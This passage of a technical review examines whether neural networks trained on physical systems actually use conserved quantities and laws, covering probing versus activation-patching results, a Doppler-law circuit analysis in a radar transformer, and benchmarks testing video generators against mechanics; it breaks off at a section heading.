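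The probe read energy with an R² of 1.00, but the transfer correlation was −0.01. Liao and Cao then trained a second, small network, called a head, on the same frozen activations to predict how far the pendulum swings before turning back, which depends only on the energy. When they used the head's prediction as the output, the same patch gave a transfer correlation of +0.97.

| System | Quantity | R² of the probe | Transfer correlation, next state | Transfer correlation, trained head |
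|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | +0.97 |
| Electrical circuit with a coil and a capacitor | energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Particle pulled towards a centre | angular momentum | 0.99 | +0.02 | +1.00 |
| Wave on a line | energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | +0.97 |
| Planet on a Kepler orbit | energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | +0.39 |
| Fluid flow (Poseidon-B) | kinetic energy | 0.92 | +0.06 | +0.85 |

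Poseidon-B, a foundation model pretrained on simulations of fluid flow, has 158 million parameters, while the other networks each have fewer than 100,000. For the pendulum, a recurrent network and a transformer gave much the same result as the simple network, with next-state correlations of +0.02. Liao and Cao conclude that the training objective determines whether a network uses a conserved quantity.

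The result for the wave needs a correction. Liao and Cao report elsewhere in the paper that a probe read energy from the next-state network with an R² of only 0.13. The 0.99 seems to come from a different network, one trained to output the energy. The wave is therefore not an example of a network encoding a quantity without using it.

### A head that depends on energy by construction

The high correlations in the last column are much less surprising than they look. Suppose the head were the linear probe, with output w·h + b, where h is the activations. Patching along w would then change the output by exactly the probe's reading for the donor minus its reading for the target, so if the probe is accurate, the transfer correlation must be close to 1. The actual heads may be more complicated, but they also had to compute a function of energy from activations in which energy lies along a known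 direction.

The pendulum network also stayed frozen, so a change of objective did not make it start using energy. The experiment shows that a second network can use energy when its task requires it. The two wave networks are better evidence that the objective matters, because Liao and Cao trained them separately and only the one that had to output energy encoded it well.

A head's dependence on a quantity is more informative when the head isn't trained to predict that quantity directly. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) studies PolarBERT, a transformer trained on data from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. PolarBERT summarises each event in 256 numbers, from which a head predicts the neutrino's direction. A sparse autoencoder found features in this summary that matched the event's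 brightness and the signal's quality. Removing or overwriting these features hardly changed the predicted direction. The autoencoder's errors don't explain this, because replacing the whole summary with the autoencoder's reconstruction moved the prediction by only 0.65 degrees on average, compared with 56 degrees when the average summary was used instead.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained another head on the same frozen summary to predict the size of the error in direction. This head did depend on the brightness and quality features, although it was not trained to output either one. Among the 20 per cent of events that it rated most reliable, the median error was 3.2 degrees, compared with 20.2 degrees when events were selected by the best single detector measurement. The pattern resembles Liao and Cao's, but here the task did not require the head to depend on brightness.

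### Reasons for a correlation of zero

The near-zero correlations are the more interesting half of Liao and Cao's result, and they have several possible explanations besides energy being unused.

Liao and Cao measured the change in one coordinate of the predicted state, so positive and negative changes may cancel. If the coordinate is angular velocity, the expected change depends on which way the pendulum is moving. At the bottom of its swing, a pendulum with angular velocity 1 has a kinetic energy of 0.5. Adding another 0.5 should raise the angular velocity to 1.41, or take it from −1 to −1.41 if the pendulum is moving the other way. Averaged over both directions of motion, the correlation between the change in angular velocity and the change in energy is zero, even if the network uses energy perfectly. Liao and Cao also compared the slope of the relationship with the slope for a random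 direction, but slopes cancel in the same way. A better measure would be the energy of the predicted state, calculated with the textbook formula, because it would increase in both cases if the network used energy to set the pendulum's speed.

The network may also store several copies of the energy. If later layers average five copies, overwriting one changes the output by only a fifth of the full amount. A correlation ignores that loss of size, but the effect can vanish altogether if later layers discard the copy that disagrees with the rest. Liao and Cao looked for this in pendulum networks whose heads had to output a quantity that depends on energy:

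| Width of the hidden layer | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² of the energy probe | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Transfer correlation | +0.36 | +0.61 | +0.70 | +0.37 | +0.19 |

The test can miss most of a real dependence. At width 64, it gives only +0.19 for a system that must use energy to do its task, and a stricter version of the estimator gave only +0.17 for the pendulum head that had scored +0.97. Liao and Cao partly answer this objection by patching up to 16 directions at once in the next-state network, which still had no more effect than random patches.

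The result can depend on where the researcher intervenes. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes transformers trained on nested brackets. Removing the encoded nesting depth from the main stream of activations did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. But changing it in the vectors that control attention showed that the network still used depth to select which earlier brackets to attend to. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that in video models, interventions had the most effect in different layers from those where physics was easiest to decode.

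Finally, the patch creates a physically impossible state. The activations now encode the donor's energy but still encode the target's angle and angular velocity, which determine a different energy. The law therefore can't be used to determine what should happen next, and it would be reasonable for a network to ignore either the energy or the angular velocity.

### Obeying a law without consulting it

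Even if the pendulum network really doesn't use energy, this is no evidence against its having learned the physics. A program can move a pendulum forward by a short time step Δt with

next θ ≈ θ + ω × Δt and next ω ≈ ω − sin θ × Δt

where ω is the angular velocity. With small enough steps, the energy stays nearly constant, although no line of the program computes it. Liao and Cao make the same point. The network receives the full state, and the full state determines the next one, so energy adds nothing.

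A fairer way to test whether the network follows Newton's law would be to patch a quantity that the update needs, such as sin θ. Increasing sin θ by 0.1 should lower the next angular velocity by 0.1 × Δt. Energy would be a better target in a network that receives incomplete information, such as the angle and the energy but not the speed.

Liao and Cao propose an algebraic rule for when a conserved quantity affects the next-state prediction. Total momentum is a weighted sum of the predicted velocities, so overwriting it should change the output. Energy depends on the square of the velocity and has no linear relation to velocity over the whole dataset, so overwriting energy should have no effect. For two bodies joined by a spring, they report a transfer correlation of −1.02 for momentum and −0.05 for energy. The momentum value is impossible because a correlation can't go below −1, and another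 part of the paper gives −0.69. The negative sign is also unexpected, because the predicted velocities should increase if the network used the donor's larger momentum. Liao and Cao treat such cases as confounded and do not count them as real use.

The rule may describe the test as much as the networks, because a linear correlation cancels out when a quantity has no linear relation to the output. As their main confirmation, Liao and Cao trained a head to output asinh(P), where P is the momentum, and the correlation became +0.60. They attribute this to the changed algebra of the output. But asinh(P) always increases with P, so the new head again depends on momentum by construction.

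The results for Poseidon-B complicate the rule further, because they fit it only near the output. There, overwriting the total of one velocity component, which is linear in the output, gave a correlation of +0.36, while overwriting kinetic energy gave −0.04. In the middle of the model, overwriting either quantity had little effect. Liao and Cao attribute this to the many nonlinear layers that follow, so the rule must also account for the distance to the output.

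### The link to out-of-distribution accuracy

Liao and Cao also report that their method predicts which models will fail on unfamiliar data. They trained twelve models on a task that a model could solve with either the relevant quantity or a shortcut. They could recover the quantity from all twelve with probes, with an R² of 1.00. For each model, they then took the transfer correlation for the trained head and subtracted the one for the model's own output. Across the twelve models, this gap correlated with out-of-distribution accuracy at r = 0.97.

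But the twelve models form two groups of six. The models that used the shortcut had a gap of about −0.13 and an accuracy of 0.14, and the others had a gap of about +0.66 and an accuracy of 1.00. Any measure that takes one value in the first group and another in the second will correlate almost perfectly with accuracy. The result shows that the gap can distinguish two very different kinds of model when probes can't. Testing whether it also predicts smaller differences in accuracy would require models that rely on the shortcut to varying degrees.

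Liao and Cao also change how they interpret the gap. For the pendulum, they take a gap of 0.98 to mean that the network encodes energy without using it, but in the shortcut task they take a large gap to mean that the model does use the quantity. Someone who applied the method to a new model would not know which interpretation to choose.

### Testing the Doppler law in a radar model

Researchers can avoid impossible states by changing the physical motion and letting the network process it from the start. Chen and colleagues do this in LAWFUL, a framework for comparing a trained network with a physical law. They demonstrate it on a transformer with 3.2 million parameters that takes the recorded positions of 53 reflective markers on a walking person's body and outputs radar spectra, which give the strength of the radar echo at each frequency.

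The law is the Doppler relation

f = 2v/λ

where v is the speed towards or away from the radar (the radial velocity), λ is the radar's wavelength and f is the shift in frequency. With a wavelength of 5 centimetres, for example, a hand moving towards the radar at 1 metre per second shifts the echo by 40 hertz. The training data contain neither v nor f as such, so the network has to work out speed from positions.

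LAWFUL needs four ingredients:

- The input bridge converts the network's input into the variables of the law. Here it calculates each marker's radial velocity from its changing distance to the radar.
- The output bridge converts the predictions of the network and the law into the same observable. For the network, this is the average frequency of the spectrum, weighted by power. For the law, it is the average Doppler shift of the markers, weighted by the surface area of the body parts they represent.
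- The family of perturbations is a set of physical changes to the input. Chen and colleagues multiply the radial part of every movement by a factor α and leave the sideways part alone. At α = 0.3 the person approaches or recedes at 30 per cent of the original speed, and at α = −1 approaching becomes receding.
- The consistency score measures how well the network's response to these changes matches the law's.

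To compute the score, they fit a line through the origin for each α, with the average frequency before the change on one axis and after it on the other. The slope for the law, m_g, is close to α, since the frequency shift is proportional to velocity. The network's slope is m_f, and the score is

1 − Σ(m_f − m_g)² / Σ(m_g − average m_g)²

where the sums run over all values of α. If the law's slopes are −1, 0 and 1 and the network's are −0.9, 0 and 0.9, the score is 1 − 0.02/2 = 0.99.

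The radar network scored 0.988. This is good agreement, but a network whose response was 11 per cent too weak at every α would get the same score. The score doesn't test the factor 2/λ, because each slope compares a model with its own unperturbed output, so a network that doubled every frequency would have the same slopes. Chen and colleagues' score therefore tests whether frequency is proportional to velocity. The evidence for the factor is the network's accuracy on measured spectra.

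Chen and colleagues tested values of α between −1.16 and 1.16. The radar can measure speeds up to 2.6 metres per second, and the fastest whole-body speed in the training data was 2.24, which gives a limit of 2.6/2.24, or about 1.16. The network followed the law closely within this range but diverged from it outside. The Doppler relation holds at far higher speeds, so the limit comes from the radar. The test therefore goes only 16 per cent beyond the speeds in the training data. They note that they can't tell whether the failure outside the range comes from the radar's limit or from unfamiliar inputs.

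The law also implies that movement at right angles to the line of sight causes practically no Doppler shift, so changing its speed should not affect the average frequency. To test this, Chen and colleagues removed all movement along that line and scaled the sideways movement. The network's response was small, as it should be, and it predicted no shift for a person standing still.

### Which components carry the response

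Chen and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network responsible for this behaviour. The transformer has a spatial half, which combines markers, and a temporal half, which combines moments in time. Each half has attention heads, which move information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes the result. The heads and feed-forward blocks make 18 components in total.

Two kinds of patching tested a candidate circuit. Both ran the network on the original recording and replaced some of its activations with those from the version with altered velocities. The sufficiency test patched only the circuit and kept everything else at its original values. If the circuit is sufficient, the output changes as if the whole network had received the altered motion. The necessity test patched everything except the circuit. If the circuit is necessary, the output no longer follows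 the law.

They built the circuits by repeatedly adding the component that most improved sufficiency and then removing any new component that was dispensable. In the control, they took the patched activations from an unrelated moment in the recording.

| Components in the circuit | Loss of score when only the circuit is patched | The same with unrelated activations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.49 | 1.82 |
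| 4 | 0.35 | 2.11 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 2.39 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 2.52 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 3.05 |

Nine of the 18 components recover 91 per cent of the original score, and seven of these are in the temporal half. When Chen and colleagues patched everything except these nine, the score fell by 3.50. A network that didn't respond to the changed velocity would have a slope of 1 for every α and a score of about −2.2, a loss of 3.2. The other nine components therefore transmit almost none of the response. The control for necessity adds little here, since unrelated activations gave a similar loss of 3.23, as expected if the other nine hardly affect the average frequency.

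The network evidently obtains radial velocity by combining several attention heads. A linear probe for velocity had an R² of only 0.019 at the start of the temporal half. Probes on single heads in the circuit reached at most 0.213, but a probe on all the circuit's heads together reached 0.761. A probe on the temporal feed-forward block reached 0.556, which fell to 0.0004 when Chen and colleagues replaced the attention output with its average.

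An attention head computes a pattern, which determines how much each moment draws on every other moment, and values, which are the information it passes on. Chen and colleagues patched these separately in all the circuit's heads. The score fell by 0.35 when they patched in only the patterns from the altered motion, and by 1.31 when they patched in only the values. The patterns' effect is unexpected, because a simple way to compute velocity is to subtract an early position from a later one with a fixed pattern, and then only the values would change with speed.

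They suggest that the network adjusts the time gap to the speed, with short gaps for fast movement and long ones for slow movement. The attention maps offer some support, since one of the two most important heads attends mainly to the start of each time window and the other mainly to the end. But the values probably contribute too. A loss of 1.31 leaves a score of about −0.3, still well above the −2.2 of a network that doesn't respond. A direct test would measure whether the gap between the attended moments shrinks as α grows.

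Chen and colleagues have tested one linear law in one small model. Their perturbations rescale the speed of the whole body and don't show what would happen if only an arm sped up. The average frequency also hides most of the spectrum, including the separate echoes from moving limbs.

### When several explanations pass the same test

An explanation that passes a patching experiment may not be the only one that would. In a network that computes XOR, Méloux and colleagues found many circuits and algorithms that passed the usual causal tests. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. The number of explanations fell when they trained a small network on several logical functions at once, but only up to about four functions.

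Chen and colleagues' circuit has the same weakness. Their search adds one component at a time and keeps those chosen at earlier stages, so a different set of nine components, or a smaller set, might work as well. One head added late attends to early moments much like a head added at the start, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the two may be partly interchangeable. The Doppler law gives no basis for choosing between such circuits because it relates velocity to frequency and doesn't describe attention heads.

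*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result about a common way to test whether a network implements an algorithm. Researchers learn an alignment, a function that converts the network's activations into the algorithm's variables and back. They then swap a variable's value between two inputs and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's does. The paper shows that, under some assumptions, if the alignment can be any invertible function, every algorithm that solves a task passes this test on every network that solves it. The main assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information in the input and that suitable activations in each layer can produce any output.

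With a flexible alignment, language models with random weights passed the test 100 per cent of the time on a task about identifying the right name in a sentence. They couldn't do the task, so the alignment itself was doing the computation. The problem is much smaller for linear alignments, whose success roughly followed the models' ability during training. Liao and Cao used single directions and Chen and colleagues used whole components, so both were restricted to linear alignments. However, a linear test will miss a quantity that the network stores in a nonlinear form.

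A known law helps most against this kind of overfitting. When Sutter and colleagues tested their alignments on names the alignments had not been trained on, the success rate dropped sharply. For a physical quantity, researchers can generate as many new cases as they like over a continuous range and calculate the right answer for each. An alignment fitted to pendulums with small swings should also work for large ones. The law also fixes the quantities and their relationship in advance, so researchers can't adjust the algorithm until it fits.

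### A patch that works through an unused route

The law is no help with a problem that Makelov and colleagues describe, in which the output is exactly right but the patch works by an unusual route. Their example is a network with one input x, three hidden units and one output:

hidden units = (x, 0, x) and output = 2 × second unit + third unit

The output is always x. The third unit carries the signal, the first has no effect on the output, and the second would affect the output but is always zero. If we run the network on x = 1 and patch in the activations for x = 5 along the direction that combines the first two units equally, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. A successful patch should produce this output, but here the third unit is unchanged, and the output changes because the difference in the first unit has activated the second.

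Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on a task where it has to choose between two names. They measured how far patching moved the model from a clear preference to none. Patching a whole feed-forward layer moved it 8 per cent the wrong way, but patching one direction in that layer moved it 46.7 per cent of the way. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, the effect fell to 13.5 per cent. For a direction in the main stream of activations, which they consider a genuine representation, the effect fell from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent.

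Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute that this is an illusion. They applied the same check to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing the part that can't affect the output also eliminated 80 per cent of this patch's effect, so the output became 1.8 instead of 5. The check therefore rejects a correct explanation too. They also note that the GPT-2 patch changed the chosen name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything.

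Both sides accept that the toy network has more than one valid description. Makelov and colleagues show that rotating the coordinates of the hidden layer swaps the roles of the directions. The law "output equals input" can't settle the dispute because both patches satisfy it for every pair of inputs.

Comparing patched activations with normal ones gives some further evidence. The toy network never produces (3, 2, 1) by itself, since its second unit is always zero. But this comparison can't decide the question alone, because legitimate patches also create unfamiliar states. Patching along the third unit, for example, gives (1, 0, 5), which the toy network never produces by itself either. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, for most shapes the normal activations can form, swapping individual coordinates will eventually produce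 a point outside the shape. If two units encode positions on a circle of radius 1, for instance, putting the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

### Following the change for several steps

A patch is less likely to succeed by accident if it must have the right consequences for longer. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested a recurrent network that predicts the motion of two discs that can collide with each other in a closed arena. The network carries a hidden state of 192 numbers from one time step to the next. They changed the hidden state once, to give one disc a different velocity along one axis, and let the network run for 12 steps without further input or correction.

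The simulator gives the exact trajectory to expect after the patch. The discs' positions should not jump at the moment of the patch, and the other disc's velocity should stay the same until a collision. A faster disc may collide earlier or miss the other disc altogether, and the network must predict these later events correctly too. The follow-up study *Compact but Moving* (2026) notes that an immediate change in output doesn't show that a network can keep predicting the altered trajectory.

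Liu and Chen restricted the patch to a few directions, which they found by comparing hidden states from original and altered motions. They used a separate linear formula to calculate the patch from the current state and the requested change in velocity, so they did not need the hidden state that the patch was meant to reproduce. Four was the smallest number of directions they tested that met all their criteria, including comparisons with random patches and with patches meant for a different change. The procedure also worked in at least two of three newly trained networks, which was the criterion they had set in advance. The same directions worked when they changed both velocity components of one disc, although they had fitted the formula only to changes in one component.

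Two discs moving in a plane have four velocity components, so four directions is a plausible number. But Liu and Chen don't match the directions to the components, and they found that the effect of a patch soon spreads through the rest of the hidden state. They had also trained the network on altered trajectories like those in the test, so it had practice continuing from a sudden change of velocity. When they tried to change a disc's position instead, the patches failed the specificity controls.

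## Video and robot world models tested against mechanics

Video models learn from recordings of everyday scenes, and roboticists have begun to use them as world models, for example to compare possible actions before a robot carries one out. The objects in these scenes obey classical mechanics, so researchers can check the models against a known law. But a video doesn't show masses or forces, and often gives no scale for converting on-screen distances into metres. Researchers therefore need tests that work without these values, or simulated scenes where the values are known.

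### Scoring generated videos

An image-to-video model receives a first frame and a text prompt and generates the rest of the clip. In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight such models 40 tasks, from free fall and pendulums to refraction and melting ice. The tasks cover more kinds of physics than earlier benchmarks that measure quantities in the video, since those mostly test mechanics. The researchers generated 1,280 videos, tracked the objects with software, and compared the measurements with the law for each task.

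Many of the tests use ratios so that unknown values cancel. A projectile launched at 45 degrees with speed v reaches a height of v²/(4g) and lands at a distance of v²/g. The height should therefore be a quarter of the distance, whatever the speed, the strength of gravity or the scale of the image.

Most measurements convert an error e into a score of 1/(1 + e/a), where a is a fixed scale. For two pendulums with periods T and lengths L, a is 0.20 and

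e = |(T₁/T₂)² / (L₁/L₂) − 1|

A pendulum four times as long as another should have twice the period. A video in which the period is only 1.8 times as long has an error of 0.19 and scores 0.51, so a modest error can produce a middling score. The physics score makes up 85 per cent of the total, and visual consistency makes up the rest. If a vision-language model rates a video's consistency below 80 out of 100, the video's physics score doesn't count.

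| Model | All 40 tasks | Free fall | Connected vessels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 57.8 | 29.5 | 97.0 |
| MiniMax-H3 | 54.9 | 25.8 | 98.2 |
| Cosmos3-Super | 42.5 | 34.5 | 97.7 |
| VBVR-Wan2.2 | 37.8 | 24.3 | 99.0 |
| Wan2.2 | 35.7 | 22.7 | 93.1 |
| LingBot-Video | 32.3 | 34.4 | 97.4 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 32.0 | 23.6 | 95.4 |
| CogVideoX1.5-5B | 18.8 | 18.0 | 94.1 |

Every free-fall video passed the consistency check, which by itself gives 12 to 15 points. The low totals mean that the distance fallen rarely grew with the square of the time. All the models did well on connected vessels, where the liquid should settle at the same level on both sides. A model can get this right by reproducing a familiar picture, without calculating pressures.

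The measurements seem sound, since simple animations that obey the laws scored an average of 97.5 for physics. Realistic videos are harder to track. When people compared two videos of the same task, the benchmark's result matched the majority judgement in 53 per cent of cases, while pairs of people agreed with each other in 59 per cent.

Video models also score low on other benchmarks. Physics-IQ Verified compares a generated video with two recordings of the same real set-up and penalises it for differing from a recording by more than the recordings differ from each other. *K2V* (2026) lists scores of 34.8 for Grok Imagine Video and 26.5 for Sora 2. Gao and colleagues object that resemblance to a recording doesn't show which law a video breaks. *Principia* (2026) avoids this problem by testing relations between the motions of two objects in about 500 scenes. *PVBench* (2026) calculates momentum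 and energy from the tracked motion and a mass ratio stated in the prompt.

Gravity cancels in the ratios that Gao and colleagues' benchmark uses, so a model can get full marks for a scene on earth even if a ball falls as slowly as it would on the moon. The benchmark also doesn't vary the conditions of an experiment to see whether the outcome changes correctly, so a model may do well by recalling how the experiment usually looks.

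### Changing gravity, speed or the height of a barrier

In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the conditions and measured the response, much as Masters and colleagues altered binding sites to see whether the predicted ligand would move. They simulated 20 kinds of household scene, such as a sliding book that knocks a can onto a shelf. They gave ten image-to-video models the first frame and a prompt specifying the gravity, friction and initial speed. Gravity ranged from the moon's 1.62 m/s² to 24 m/s².

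Researchers measured gravity in a generated video by simulating the same scene with many values of gravity and choosing the one that best matched the motion. They had to fix the friction coefficient, μ, first, because a sliding object slows at a rate of μg and its motion therefore gives only the product of μ and g. For example, a deceleration of 1.96 m/s² fits a coefficient of 0.2 on Earth or 1.21 on the moon.

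The models barely responded to the stated gravity. The rank correlation between stated and measured gravity was between −0.13 and +0.16, compared with +0.77 for physically correct videos. In one MiniMax-H3 video, the prompt specified the moon's gravity, but the objects moved as if gravity were 11.8 m/s².

Li and colleagues also tested models on pairs of conditions on either side of a threshold, such as a speed at which the book tips the can onto the shelf and a lower one at which it doesn't. The best model got both outcomes right in 42 per cent of pairs. MiniMax-H3 got 67 to 70 per cent of single outcomes near a threshold right, but got both right in only 19 to 23 per cent of pairs. If its errors were independent, it would have got both right in nearly half the pairs, so it probably often generates the same outcome on both sides. Fine-tuning a model on simulated videos with varied conditions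 reduced the errors in gravity, friction and speed, even for kinds of scene left out of the training.

In *Motion Without State*, a separate group, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), changed the visible scene but kept the law the same. They showed nine models a ball on a track with a hump. A freely rolling ball can't rise above its release height because it lacks the energy. In the generated videos, balls crossed 43 of the 49 humps that were higher than the release point. This evidence is unusually clear because it doesn't depend on the ball's mass or the playback speed, and friction would only make the crossing harder.

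On wavy tracks, the ball's speed rose and fell with the local slope, but the ball hardly accelerated over the whole descent. The generated motion resembled

rate of change of speed = −g × slope − b × (speed − preferred speed)

where a downhill slope is negative. With b = 0, the ball keeps all the speed it gains and conserves energy. With a large b, it soon returns to its preferred speed. The fitted values correspond to a memory of 0.07 to 0.74 seconds. Close-ups of short stretches of track would look plausible, although the ball has no lasting store of energy.

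Apparent gravity also depends on clip length, and was 5.6 to 7.3 times as strong in 3-second clips as in 8-second clips. This is roughly what we would expect if the models stretched the same event to fill the clip, since (8/3)² is about 7.1. We can therefore learn little about a model from an absolute value such as 11.8 m/s². But clip length can't explain the low correlations in *PhysResponse* if a model's clips are the same length for every stated gravity.

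Prompts can also inflate scores. In scenes where a ball should bounce into a tray, six of seven models showed the ball reaching it in 98 to 100 per cent of videos when the prompt named the tray. With a neutral prompt, the models' rates fell by 33 to 96 percentage points.

### A third of the way through a video encoder

A model that generates physically inaccurate videos may still represent physics internally. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) looked for such representations in encoders, which convert videos into activations but don't generate video. The encoders included V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting the representations of hidden parts of a video, and VideoMAE-v2, which learns by filling in missing pixels.

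Joseph and colleagues fitted linear probes at every layer to distinguish possible from impossible events. In the impossible videos, an object might vanish behind a screen or turn from a cube into a cone. Each has a matching possible video that differs only at the moment of the violation, so the probes can't rely on colour or texture.

In the early layers, the probes were right about 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. About a third of the way through the network, accuracy rose sharply to between 85 and 95 per cent. This happened in all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, with a similar rise in the largest VideoMAE-v2. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the output.

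They then used simulated videos of a single ball whose exact motion they knew. Probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction only from about the depth at which the impossible events became detectable. To see how widely the information about direction and plausibility was spread, they repeatedly fitted a probe and removed what it had used from the activations, until nothing readable remained. This took 40 to 50 rounds for direction and about 20 for the distinction between possible and impossible events. The parts of the activations used for direction and for plausibility were nearly at right angles, with an average angle of 69 degrees.

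Joseph and colleagues conclude that the encoders have no compact physics engine, meaning a small set of variables such as position and velocity that serves every task. The number of rounds partly supports this. A direction in a plane needs only two numbers, its sine and cosine, so an encoder that spreads it over dozens of dimensions is not storing it compactly. But those dimensions may hold redundant copies of one variable that later layers still use as a unit.

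The near-right angle is weaker evidence. Impossible events can happen to objects moving in any direction, so knowing the direction of motion does little to show whether an event is possible. Even a conventional physics engine would therefore store the two separately. A more informative test would be to remove the direction and check whether judgments of plausibility get worse.

Joseph and colleagues came close to this by blocking attention between nearby parts of the video in the layers where direction emerges.

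| Attention blocked | R² for direction | Accuracy on possible and impossible events (%) | Accuracy on still images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Nearby in space | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| Nearby in time | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| Nearby in both, over shorter distances | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |

They infer that both abilities depend on the same local attention, but the interventions affected the two differently. Blocking attention in time reduced the plausibility probe almost to guessing but left direction fairly readable. The last intervention made direction nearly unreadable and left plausibility well above chance. These results suggest more strongly than the angle does that the plausibility judgement doesn't depend on the direction that the probes read.

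They could also set the ball's direction, as decoded from V-JEPA 2, to within 0.5 degrees of a target by altering the activations along all the probe directions together. Altering the activations along only one left an error of more than 80 degrees. But they measured success by decoding the ball's direction. That measure depends on the probe directions by construction, as Liao and Cao's trained heads did. The encoder produces no video that would show whether the ball turned.

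### Reading speed and gravity from video generators

In a video diffusion model, one network compresses the video and a transformer learns to remove noise from the compressed version. The model generates videos starting from pure noise, so researchers who want to study an existing video first have to convert it into a form the transformer can process.

*The Invisible Hand of Physics* runs the generation process backwards, from a finished video to noise, and records the activations along the way. Linear probes on these activations in WAN-1.3B, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B could distinguish possible from impossible events. Accuracy averaged 81.3 per cent for WAN, compared with 71.4 per cent for a version of V-JEPA 2. Probes on the compressed videos did no better than guessing, so the distinction became readable only inside the transformer.

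The figures for WAN and V-JEPA 2 are averages over all layers, which favours WAN. V-JEPA 2 is near chance for the first third of its layers, and this lowers its average even if its best layers are as good as WAN's. WAN's best layer reached 88.9 per cent, within the range that Joseph and colleagues found for encoders. On IntPhys 2, which has photorealistic scenes and moving cameras, both kinds of model scored only about 55 to 68 per cent.

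The reversal works only if it takes small steps. With 20 steps instead of 100, the recovered noise still reproduced the video fairly well, but probe accuracy fell from 82 to 57 per cent. The paper concludes that the physical information belongs to the exact path between noise and video.

In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) added noise directly to simulated videos, ran each model once, and could still read physical quantities from the activations. They used three larger models and 200 videos for each of three scenes: a rolling ball, two colliding balls, and a ball in flight. The table compares probes on the activations with probes on the model's own input, which consists of the noisy compressed video and the first frame.

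| Quantity | Wan 2.1: activations / input (R²) | CogVideoX-1.5: activations / input (R²) | Open-Sora 2.0: activations / input (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the rolling ball | 0.98 / 0.84 | 0.98 / 0.85 | 0.91 / 0.78 |
| Gravity acting on the ball in flight | 0.92 / 0.27 | 0.90 / 0.21 | 0.61 / 0.30 |
| Total momentum of the colliding balls | 0.74 / 0.50 | 0.76 / 0.22 | 0.58 / 0.59 |

The gravity result is the most informative because gravity is hard to read from the input. Information about gravity is also stored locally, at the ball's position. These probes used only the activations there, about 1 to 2 per cent of the total. When the probes used an average over the whole frame instead, R² for gravity in Wan fell from 0.92 to 0.13. When Kneifl and colleagues shuffled the labels, R² dropped to about zero.

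The probes also worked in changed scenes, with a different floor, a can instead of a ball, another camera angle, or five balls instead of two. After Kneifl and colleagues used ten videos to adjust each probe's scale and offset, the median R² was 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX, but only 0.30 for Open-Sora. Without this adjustment, many probes did worse than guessing the average.

The gravity probe reads the acceleration of one ball in one video. The simulated values ran from 0.14 to 0.26 m/s², at most about a fortieth of the earth's gravity, so familiarity with normal falling objects wouldn't have given the answer. But measuring an acceleration doesn't require knowing that gravity accelerates all objects equally. Kneifl and colleagues note that their probes read physical states and don't test the laws that connect them. Activations from before a collision also contained much information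 about the speed afterwards, but the transformer receives the whole noisy clip at once, so this isn't a forecast.

### Turning a rolling ball around

Kneifl and colleagues then tested whether the activations affect the generated motion. They chose 52 random starting points from which each model normally generates a ball rolling left. During the first quarter of the denoising steps, they pushed the activations towards the probe's direction for rightward motion.

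| Intervention | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push towards rightward motion: ball rolls right | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| Prompt asks for rightward motion: ball rolls right | 30% | 1.7% | 4% |
| Push the opposite way: ball rolls right | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Push the opposite way: ball still rolls recognisably left | 77% | 50% | 33% |

The first three rows are good evidence that these activations help determine the ball's direction. The last row shows that the pushes also disrupt many videos, since a push towards leftward motion should not have affected a ball that was already rolling left.

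The successful push used a separate vector for every position and moment in the clip. A single vector averaged over all of them didn't work. The push may therefore have added the image of a ball moving right instead of changing a stored velocity. Kneifl and colleagues could not steer other quantities. Steering gravity would have allowed a more exact test, because the law gives the expected path for each value of gravity.

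A probe reads gravity from CogVideoX-1.5 with an R² of 0.90, but the model's free-fall videos scored only 18 out of 100 in Gao and colleagues' benchmark. Without the points for consistency, the physics score is only about 4 to 7.

These results are compatible because the two tasks are different. In the probing experiments, the model receives a video that already obeys the law and only has to represent the motion in it. When the model generates a video from pure noise, it has to produce motion that obeys the law.

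Researchers could find where generation goes wrong by probing a model's activations while it generates a faulty fall and comparing the motion they encode with the motion in the finished video. If the activations encode a steady acceleration that the video lacks, the model loses it in later steps. If they encode the faulty motion, the model never represented a correct fall. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* adds noise to individual layers during generation, but it evaluates the resulting videos with its own plausibility probes instead of measuring their motion.

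### Why free motion can't reveal mass

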